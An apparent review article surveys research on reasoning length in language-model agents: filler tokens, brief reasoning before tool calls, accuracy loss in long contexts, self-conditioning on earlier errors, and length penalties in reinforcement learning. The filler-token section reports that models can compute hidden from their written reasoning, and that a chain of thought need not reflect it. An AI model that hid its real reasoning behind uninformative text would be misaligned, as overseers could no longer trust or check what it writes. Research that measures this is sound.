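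The researchers also ran the rewriting experiment on four models and eight benchmarks. In one problem, a child has 6 toys, gets 8 more, gives away 5 and doubles the rest. The short version of the trace is three lines of sums, and the long one spells out the same sums in full sentences. The models finished the answer with the numbers masked. Longer versions usually improved scores, typically by 1 to 4 points, but the results varied widely. On a task about coin flips, the verbose text lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 21 points and raised Qwen3-32B's by 16. This variation makes it hard to attribute the average gain to length.

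Another of their experiments separates length from content more cleanly. Six models received GSM8K questions and a trace based on the correct solution, cut off before the final step. A trace of about 19 words raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. Padding that trace to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. A 139-word trace with real explanation beat the padded one on every model, by 2 to 25 points.

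The weakest model gained most from the fuller explanation and strong models gained little, as one would expect if weaker models need more steps written out. In a separate test, compressing a model's own 300-word traces to about 27 words while keeping the computation caused no loss of accuracy on 300 problems.

### Filler tokens

If only content matters, meaningless text should not help. The standard test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which replaced a model's reasoning with a string of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. But it also showed that dots could match written reasoning on certain tasks, at least in small transformers trained on suitable examples. William Merrill, who co-wrote that paper, told Quanta Magazine in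 *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that nothing guarantees a chain of thought means anything.

Like any other token, each dot gives the model another pass through its layers. But the dot is the same whatever the layers computed, so it can't carry a result into the next pass as a written number can. Filler therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence, so a transformer with filler still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

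Many newer models benefit from filler without special training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models answering without reasoning, either immediately or after the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows accuracy without and with this filler for five of them.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
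| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |

The largest gain was 30 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. That figure is less reliable because the researchers couldn't insert the filler into the model's output themselves, which may have affected which answers they counted. GPT-5.5's result is less reliable for the same reason, and it had almost no room to improve.

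*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what happens inside two open models at the filler positions. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, but its accuracy on adding two numbers recalled from memory rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler helped only when it came after the question. In the addition task, a model might have to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers could decode the first number from the early dots, the second from later ones, and the sum from the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, they could still decode both numbers but not the sum.

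When the model wrote out its reasoning on the equations, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions.

Some of the benefit may not come from extra computation on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues found one case in which filler still helped when its tokens could not attend to the question. The wrong filler can also reduce accuracy. Lists of animals or fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 91% to near zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format.

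These results are compatible with the padding experiment because filler helps a model that has no other room for intermediate computation, whereas Wang and Reid added padding to traces that already contained the steps. Baherwani and colleagues also note that the gains from filler are small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning. For an agent, the same row of dots follows every question, so the dots can't preserve a finding for later turns, such as that the clock is fine.

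### Thinking before a single tool call

Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, comes closer to what an agent does. He used 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with a user's request and two to four functions. The model had to pick the right function and fill in its arguments. The prompt told it to think in at most a given number of tokens, the software stopped it at that number, and a second prompt asked for the call. Accuracy at the six budgets was:

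| Reasoning tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

A finer sweep on 100 tasks put the best budget even lower, at 8 to 16 tokens. The errors of the 1.5-billion-parameter model show what the brief reasoning did:

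| Reasoning tokens | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Wrong arguments | No readable call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 256 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% |

With 32 tokens, the model wrote things like "I can use Heron's formula" and then called the matching function. Argument errors became more common, probably because many tasks that used to fail at the choice of function now got as far as the arguments. With 256 tokens, the model again chose wrong functions more often, and it also invented some, such as `photosynthesis.process` in a weather task.

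Qi attributes the collapse to worse reasoning. Repeating the format instructions just before the call didn't prevent it, which is evidence against the alternative that long reasoning pushes those instructions too far back. Another possible explanation is that the models couldn't stop. Both Qwen models filled every budget, and Qi takes this to mean that the budget never forced them past a natural stopping point. But a model that settles on a function after 16 tokens of a 256-token budget and doesn't stop has to fill the other 240 tokens with something, and photosynthesis in a weather task looks like drift into another problem. Phi-3-mini stopped early on 68% of tasks at the 256-token budget, and its accuracy fell much less. So the collapse may be partly a failure to stop, in which case it would be weak evidence about long reasoning that has a purpose.

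The best evidence that content matters comes from a template that made the model name a function and then list the key arguments, in at most 30 tokens. With this template, the smaller Qwen model scored 64.0% and the larger scored 83.0%, about the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning. The template also eliminated invented functions.

It is unclear how far a result from a 1.5-billion-parameter model generalises. A little reasoning helped all three models, but the fall below the no-reasoning score occurred only in the two Qwen models. All three are small, date from 2024 and had no special training in reasoning. *Critical Thinking* (Lee, Rush and Vafa, 2025) found that models with such training reach their best accuracy at longer lengths. It also found that the best length rises with the number of consecutive steps a task needs (an average correlation of 0.80), and much less with the number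 of states the model has to distinguish (0.23).

Choosing among four functions takes few steps, so a peak below 32 tokens isn't surprising. An agent that has to combine a test log, three files and a constraint from turn 5 probably needs more reasoning. Qi acknowledges that tasks with several steps may behave differently. Each of his tasks also ended after one call, so nothing the model wrote could help it later.

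### What "verbose" has to mean

Suppose the agent repairing the login writes a 200-token trace. It contains two findings (the credential lasts 3,600 seconds and the clock is fine), a check, an abandoned guess and a lot of padding. If the agent were limited to 50 tokens, it could drop any of these. If it then lost track of the task, we couldn't tell from the token count which omission was responsible.

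*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes measuring reasoning by the share of tokens whose prediction keeps changing until the model's deeper layers, and finds that this share correlates strongly with accuracy. But the share reflects how much computation tokens take, which can differ from how useful they are later. A finding such as "the clock is fine" may take very little computation to write and still save the agent a search on turn 90.

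Deleting abandoned guesses seems to help within one answer, but over a long session, a note that the agent has already ruled something out could stop it from trying the same thing again. The short summaries that Feng and colleagues tested would keep that note and leave out the exploration that led to it.

The hypothesis is testable only if "verbose" means using more words for the same findings, decisions and checks. The strong version then predicts that an agent using 200 tokens to record these will stay on track better than one using 50. The experiments on single answers give little reason to expect that, at least for models trained to reason.

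A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, namely that agents under pressure to write less will leave out findings, reasons or checks they later need. To test this, an experimenter has to compare the content of the traces as well as their length, then check whether the agent later repeats or contradicts what the shorter ones omit.

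## Does a longer context make agents lose the thread?

In the experiments on single answers, a model's extra words could do no further harm once it had answered, but in a session they stay in the context and could become the clutter described in the rival hypothesis.

The extra text might hurt through its length alone, by distracting the model, or by containing mistakes that the model repeats. If length alone is the cause, an agent should cut text whatever its content. But if the model is repeating old mistakes, shortening the history would help only if it removed them.

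### Length without distraction

Early research on long contexts mostly tested whether models could find information. The best-known result, from "Lost in the Middle", is that models make less use of material in the middle of a long text than at its beginning or end. In an agent's session, the user's request is at the beginning, where models make more use of it, while findings from earlier turns end up in the middle as the session grows.

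In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer context makes a model perform worse even when it can retrieve all the information it needs. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the facts at the start and the question at the end. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%.

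Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the damage but didn't remove it. The researchers then masked the inserted tokens, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, which stayed as far apart as before. On GSM8K's word problems, Llama still lost 19.6 points and Mistral-7B lost 15.1. Du and colleagues connect this to a bias that training introduces in how models handle positions.

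Larger commercial models of the time mostly did better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and none on a simple addition task, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions but at most 6 on any other task. The large drop looks more like a problem with that task than a general effect of length.

Newer evidence also shows large differences between models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models answering questions about documents. When the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median drop was 10.4 points. Llama 3.1 405B dropped 26.5 points, and one model did not drop at all.

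Du and colleagues propose a remedy that involves more writing, in which the model first copies out the relevant facts and then solves the problem from the copy alone. With 26,250 tokens of context, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. A good note could do the same for an agent, but the gain here also depended on removing the long text from the model's context.

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) tests a context closer to an agent's history. After a web agent completes one part of a task, the researchers insert 25,000 to 150,000 tokens of past work on unrelated tasks, including thoughts and reflections, before the agent continues. According to the review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), success rates of 40–50% on short versions of such tasks can fall below 10% in a longer history, mainly because agents lose track of the objective and get stuck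 in loops. Because the inserted thoughts concerned other tasks, the result is stronger evidence about the risk of running many jobs in one session than about an agent that writes at length about its current job.

### Longer contexts shorten reasoning

A long context can also change how much a model writes. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five reasoning models on the same problems presented alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, and after an unrelated problem in the same conversation. The table shows how the Shakespeare passage affected the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

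| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1% → 82.1% | 12,364 → 6,939 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1% → 82.6% | 3,638 → 2,047 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3% → 57.6% | 10,762 → 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% → 89.6% | 12,927 → 10,922 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6% → 78.0% | 11,121 → 7,619 |

All five models wrote less reasoning, but the effect on accuracy varied widely. The largest cut was in Gemini 3 Flash, whose reasoning shrank by 74%, to 3,334 tokens, when it had already answered an unrelated question. Its accuracy fell by less than a point.

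Most of the missing text was the model checking its work. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the Shakespeare text in the context shortened the reasoning before the first candidate answer by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%. The researchers then took nearly finished traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 with different amounts of irrelevant text in the context. The model ended its reasoning 21% of the time with no irrelevant text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, fell from 11% of the continuations to 5%. Since the reasoning up to that point was identical, the added context must have caused the difference.

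Late in a session, an agent may therefore check its work less even if nobody has told it to be brief. Forcing it to check more might not fully solve the problem, because Rodionov and colleagues found that forced checks also worked less well when the context contained irrelevant text.

### Conversations that go wrong

Irrelevant essays are a poor stand-in for what an agent writes, which is mostly about its task. Conversations are better because the model's earlier answers stay in the context and affect what comes next. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later reveals that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

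Splitting an instruction across several messages lowered scores by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task, compared with giving the complete instruction at once. Combining the same pieces into one message kept 95.1% of the original performance, so splitting the instruction lost little information. When the pieces came in separate messages, the models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

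Laban and Hayashi suggest that verbose answers are part of the reason models get lost. Longer answers contained more assumptions, and a model could later confuse its own assumptions with the user's requirements. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote answers that were 33% longer on average than the other models' answers, and they got just as lost. The link between long answers and getting lost is only an association, since a model might also write more because it lacks information.

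Another of their tests gives better evidence that the conversation itself does harm. When the simulated user restated every requirement after the last turn, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when given the same list with no prior conversation. The remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier exchanges in the context, including the model's premature answers.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than a lack of capability. If so, an agent that gets a complete bug report at the start should be less vulnerable. But it can still guess the wrong cause for the bug and later read its own guess as fact.

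In real conversations, a model can often reply well without most of its earlier text. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing all earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of the next reply while using about an eighth of the context. But 36.4% of the user messages made sense without any history, which is rarely true of a message 90 turns into a debugging session.

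### A long task with nothing to plan

A model that fails at a long task may have chosen a bad plan or made a mistake while carrying out a good one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct answers on the first two turns are 88 and 57. The model had to reply with only the total, without writing any reasoning.

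All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, but they struggled when they had to do both while keeping track of a total.

The researchers scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make every later answer wrong. Accuracy still fell as the session went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy on turn 100. If accuracy is below its starting level even when the history has no errors, the length of the context caused the drop. Any further drop as the share of errors rises is caused by the errors.

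Sinha and colleagues found that length and earlier errors both reduce accuracy. The biggest models they tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history had no errors, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But these models became less accurate as the researchers added errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn in training to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

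Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. They were equally accurate on turn 100 whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. The models may also have processed each turn independently, because the software removed old reasoning traces from the history and the new traces didn't refer back to earlier answers.

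This is good evidence for writing some reasoning on every turn. It can't show whether an agent should keep that reasoning afterward, because reasoning from earlier turns was never in the context. Also, an agent's next step often depends on why it took the last one, which is never true when keeping a running total.

Telling Gemma 3 to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. In that version, the researchers had to leave the old reasoning in the history, because without it the models copied the bare answers they saw and stopped reasoning after a few turns. Pressure to be brief could have a similar effect on an agent, with each terse turn making the next more likely to be terse, though models trained to reason seem less prone to this.

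Asking the models to recheck the total on every turn helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but in this task the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

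Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could process no more than six. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 processed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 processed 432 and GPT-5 processed 2,176. In a related test on Gemma 3, using the same number of tokens as reasoning to generate many short answers and take a majority vote gave only a small gain.

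Real agents may have the same problem. In a review of annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld were judged to resemble self-conditioning, such as an agent that endlessly rephrased the same search. These are rough estimates, because whether a step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

### From step accuracy to task length

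Small differences in accuracy per step can make a large difference to how long a task an agent can finish. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of all the others, and can't repair a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps without an error is p multiplied by itself H times. To find the length at which this chance falls to s, set

p^H = s,

and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H·ln(p) = ln(s). Therefore

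H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | about 2 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 22 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 223 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is approximately −(1 − p). The length at 50% success is therefore roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

We can learn only so much about long sessions from the single-answer experiments, because small losses of accuracy compound over many steps. If terse reasoning lowered an agent's accuracy per step from 99.5% to 99%, it would halve the length of task the agent could finish, from about 138 steps to 69. In Qi's experiment with 200 function calls, that half-point difference is one call. A small loss of accuracy from the longer context that verbose reasoning creates could matter just as much.

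Real agents don't meet the formula's assumptions. For example, p isn't constant if accuracy falls as the context grows. Suppose the error rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each step. The agent then has an even chance of completing about 108 steps without a mistake, compared with 693 if the rate stayed at 0.1%.

Under self-conditioning, errors aren't independent, because one error makes the next more likely. This doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, which ends at the first error. But most agents can recover from an error if they notice it, and self-conditioning makes each error much more harmful to them. For example, an agent that is 99% accurate per step until it makes a mistake on step 20, and 95% accurate afterward, will make about four more mistakes on average over the next 80 steps. If its accuracy had stayed at 99%, it would have averaged fewer than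 one.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that the decline comes from the number of steps rather than the length of the context. Nine models carried out sequences of up to 32 operations, such as updating account balances, in one condition with the full history and in another with only a carried-over state and a few recent turns. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with the shortened one, so cutting the context made the decline steeper.

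The finding is evidence against shortening a history indiscriminately, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the cut also removed the models' earlier work. Most of the models were old or small. The paper's projections for real benchmarks are also unreliable. It gives a 42% success rate at 8 steps for an average accuracy of 0.61 per step, but its own formula gives about 2%.

The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on building 3D worlds in code, GPT-6 Astra scored roughly a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. Claude Fable 5.1's scores fell by a similar amount in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model.

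### Why a clean history can mislead

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how a model can depend on its own text for both correct and incorrect values. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed 400 records one at a time and wrote a line for each that included a count of the records so far. It never got the count wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps.

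Serval then placed a block of irrelevant text before each record, which the software removed after the model replied. This made the context only about 14% longer at step 100, but the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the model's work on individual records hardly suffered. A block listing the codes the model had already seen helped it recognise duplicates, but also made the count go wrong in every run. So even relevant text can disrupt something else a model is tracking.

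In a follow-up without those blocks, he secretly added 10 to one of the counts the model had written. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, the model corrected itself within two steps. Reminders also helped when the irrelevant blocks were present: the model made errors in 15 of 20 runs without reminders and in none of 20 with them. But the reminders came from a program that knew the right answer, and agents usually don't have such a program.

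Removing a mistake from an agent's history works in an arithmetic problem, where the history is all there is, but it doesn't undo any changes the mistake made to files or databases. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had put a wrong value into a plan, such as the wrong meal in a weekly menu. They froze 319 such situations, edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They then measured the share of the next few entries that ended up correct.

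A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history to falsely show the agent entering the right value originally also revealed that value, but it lowered the score from 50% to 44%. The new agent presumably didn't fix the entry because the history showed it as already correct.

Suppose the agent repairing the login had saved a wrong expiry time in `auth.py`. Deleting that step from its history would remove a bad example, but the agent would also lose its reason to go back and correct the file. It needs a short, accurate record of the mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues' agents were all continuing another model's work, and most ran out of steps, so the size of the effect may differ for an agent reading its own history.

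### Shrinking responses over six hours

*Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how much agents write during hours of realistic work. The researchers ran six models on 75 machine-learning competitions, three times each, at maximum reasoning effort. Each agent worked in a single session for up to six hours, writing training code, running experiments and trying to improve its score. The table shows the average number of output tokens per response.

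| Model | Hours 0–2 | Hours 3–5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,008 | 555 | −45.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 658 | 389 | −41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,138 | 696 | −38.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 337 | 214 | −36.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 586 | 390 | −33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 682 | 479 | −29.8% |

The agents' progress slowed as their responses got shorter. Li and colleagues treat response length as a proxy for how intensely an agent reasons, and call the combination "long-horizon deceleration". But the two trends could be related in several ways.

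Shorter responses might cause the slowdown, if the agents were considering fewer ideas and checking less. This is plausible because the Shakespeare experiments show that a longer context can reduce reasoning on the same problem. The slowdown might instead cause the shorter responses, since an agent that has run out of promising ideas has less to write about.

The remaining steps might also need less text. Early on, an agent writes whole training programs, while later it may only change a setting or check whether a job has finished. The token counts include the code in tool calls, so they could fall by a third even if the reasoning stayed the same. Agents could also stop before the six hours were up, so the later averages may cover a different mix of competitions.

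One case study shows that late progress doesn't require longer responses. In a competition on smartphone positioning, Kimi K3 returned to the task after five hours and cut the best error so far from 4.29 to 2.77. Its first 20 responses after returning averaged 848 tokens, compared with 1,010 for the last 20 of its previous session.

Kimi K3 could return because this run used the researchers' own workflow, in which two models take turns on the same files. Each session ends after at most five experiments, and the next model starts with an empty context. Across six such setups, the agents kept 86.4% of their early response length, compared with 60.7% for the same models working alone. The best pair, Claude Opus 5 followed by GPT-5.6-sol, won medals in 78.2% of competitions, while the better of the two won them in 72.4% when working alone.

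The fresh context may not be what helps, because the workflow also brings in a second model with different strengths and has one model review the other's final result. It may not be what makes the responses longer either, because an agent that takes over another agent's files has to work out what they contain. In a competition on volcanic eruptions, the same model's responses were 1.6 to 3.6 times as long after four of its five returns as at the end of its previous session. A difference between models can't explain this, but the other model had changed the files in the meantime.

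The researchers also varied how often GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3 swapped. With GPT-5.6-sol going first, the pair won medals in 65.3% of competitions when they swapped after every experiment, 66.7% when they swapped after every three, and 70.7% after every five. Letting each session run until the agent stopped by itself raised the rate to 77.3%. If long contexts were the main problem, more frequent resets should have helped. They didn't, but they also gave more of the six hours to Kimi K3, the weaker model. With Kimi K3 first, however, the five-experiment limit raised the rate from 56.0% to 66.7%. Each of these figures comes from a single run through the 75 competitions. To isolate the effect of context, someone would have to stop an agent after three hours and restart the same model with the same files and an empty history.

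## How does training for shorter answers work, and when does it cost accuracy?

The agents in the six-hour competitions wrote less as the hours passed, though nobody told them to. Developers can also make a model brief deliberately by training it with a length penalty.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. It writes a group of answers to each training question, often eight or sixteen, and a program gives every answer a score called the reward, such as 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that answers scoring above their group's average become more likely and those scoring below it become less likely. Researchers call the model's way of answering at any given moment its policy. A common algorithm, GRPO, measures how well an answer did within its group by

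advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer of 500 tokens gets the same reward as a correct answer of 15,000. A length penalty lowers the reward for the longer answer.

### What the simplest penalty pays for

The simplest version, as Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write it, is

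reward = 1 − γL for a correct answer of L tokens, and 0 for a wrong one.

Here γ is the amount of reward a correct answer loses for each token. If a policy is right with probability p and its correct answers are all L tokens long, its average reward is p(1 − γL). The table compares two policies at γ = 0.0001.

| Policy | Accuracy | Reward for a correct answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens per answer | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
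| 6,000 tokens per answer | 90% | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Training favours the policy that is wrong half the time. Even a 6,000-token policy that never made a mistake would only tie with it. With half the penalty per token, the average rewards are 0.45 for the less accurate policy and 0.63 for the more accurate one, so training favours the more accurate one. The two policies tie at a penalty of about 0.00009 per token, so a small error in setting γ can reverse which one the model learns.

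A length penalty can also discourage some correct answers. In a group of eight answers, for example, six might be right at 2,000 tokens, one right at 6,000 and one wrong, with an average reward of 0.65. The long correct answer earns 0.40, which is below average, so training makes it less likely. That does no harm if the question really needs only 2,000 tokens, but the model uses the same weights for every other question, including ones that need 6,000.

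Peng and colleagues blame the damage on two faults. One is that a fixed penalty on length ignores difficulty. It penalizes correct answers to hard questions most, because they are long, and may be too weak to remove padding from answers to easy ones.

The other fault is that wrong answers, which earn zero, distort the comparison of lengths. If n of G answers are correct and their average length is L̄, the advantage of a correct answer before GRPO divides by the standard deviation is

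(1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G)·L̄).

The formula compares the answer's length with only a fraction of the average length. When two out of eight answers are correct and both have 4,000 tokens, each is penalized as if it were 3,000 tokens too long. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this penalty completely when the correct answers are equally long. The argument therefore applies fully only to algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation.

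### Ways to soften the penalty

Truncation sets a token limit instead of penalizing each token. Answers within the limit earn the normal reward, and longer ones earn nothing. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that this crude penalty works well and that earlier attempts lost accuracy because of faults in the training algorithm. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with a limit of 4,000 tokens and found three such faults.

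Cutting off many answers made the advantage estimates noisier. Their average variance rose from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Scaling rewards by the spread across the whole batch of questions, instead of within each group, raised accuracy by about 3% at roughly the same answer length.

The algorithm also caps how far one update can change a token's probability, and it ignores tokens that go past the cap. Only about 1% of tokens did, but many of them were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses to start a check or a new approach. Raising the upper cap kept these words in the training signal.

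Finally, the model at first learned nothing from about half the questions, because all 16 answers scored zero and none was better than the rest. Later, all 16 answers were correct for almost 40% of questions. The researchers discarded both kinds and drew new questions. Without this step, the model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, the answers quickly became shorter, then grew longer again as the model took on harder questions.

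Another remedy is to apply the penalty mainly to questions the model already solves. One method, ALP, multiplies the penalty per token by how often the model answers that question correctly, and applies it to right and wrong answers alike. If a model used the two styles in the table equally often, it would be right 70% of the time, and the penalty would fall to 0.00007 per token. The average reward would then be 0.50 − 0.14 = 0.36 for the short style and 0.90 − 0.42 = 0.48 for the long one, so training would favour the more accurate style.

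Peng and colleagues also scale the pressure for shorter answers by the share of correct answers, but they compare lengths only among the correct ones, so being short doesn't raise a wrong answer's reward.

Many tasks, such as predicting what a shopper will search for next, have no single correct answer to check. To train a model for this task, the RecGPT-Mobile Team first scored each prediction for quality and then compared the lengths of those that passed (*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report*, 2026). It penalised only reasoning beyond a budget, which it set from the shorter passing answers to the same input. Compared with training for quality alone, the full method cut the median reasoning from 62 tokens to 14 and raised the quality score from 73.2% to 78.6%. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because part of that score came from the same model-based judge that had supplied part of the reward.

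A penalty can also apply to only part of an answer. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a method that penalizes only what a model writes after it first reaches the correct result. If a 6,000-token trace first contains the right result at token 4,500, the penalty is 1,500/6,000 = 0.25. Earlier work isn't penalized, even if it includes wrong results that the model later corrected. But the method discourages checking a result that happens to be right, and the model has no way to identify those results beforehand.

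Developers can also alternate phases with and without a penalty so that the model can recover methods it stopped using under the penalty, but answers may grow longer again in the penalty-free phases. The shopping model's training used a continuous version of this idea. A controller increased the pressure to be brief when acceptable answers ran over budget and relaxed it when they didn't. The complete method included other safeguards too, so we can't tell from the team's headline result how well the controller would work alone.

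### The same pressure, opposite results

With all three repairs, Liu and colleagues cut answer length by over 70% without losing accuracy relative to the original model, and did better than earlier methods for shortening reasoning. Accuracy did fall when Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with a plain penalty in *Selective Latent Thinking*. After 50 training steps, the model's average answer on GSM8K, the set of easier word problems, had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%.

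Xie and colleagues subtracted 0.005 from the reward for each token, whether the answer was right or wrong. On these figures, the model's average reward before training was its accuracy minus the length penalty, or 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147. After 50 steps it was 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209. Training therefore raised the reward by more than 40%, as it was designed to, while the model got worse at maths.

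If the same length penalty had applied only to correct answers, and right and wrong answers had been equally long, the original model would have earned an average reward of 0.328 and the shortened one 0.304. Penalizing wrong answers too was enough to put the shortened model ahead, because it raised the reward for keeping failed attempts short on problems the model couldn't solve.

In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on three larger models. One method penalized length relative to fixed limits, and another relative to the other answers in the group. Their own method gives extra weight to the shortest correct answer in each group instead of penalizing length. The table shows some of their results alongside others. Each row except the Llama result averages several benchmarks.

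| Source | Model and method | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, plain penalty | 78 → 29 | 53.9% → 35.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B, plain penalty | 4,522 → 2,981 | 72.5% → 68.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | DeepScaleR-1.5B, lengths compared among correct answers | 4,522 → 3,095 | 72.5% → 72.2% |
| *Correct, Concise and Complete* | Qwen3-32B, penalty after the first correct result | 7,294 → 4,372 | 74.8% → 72.2% |
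| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, penalty relative to the group | 8,809 → 2,993 | 68.4% → 60.3% |
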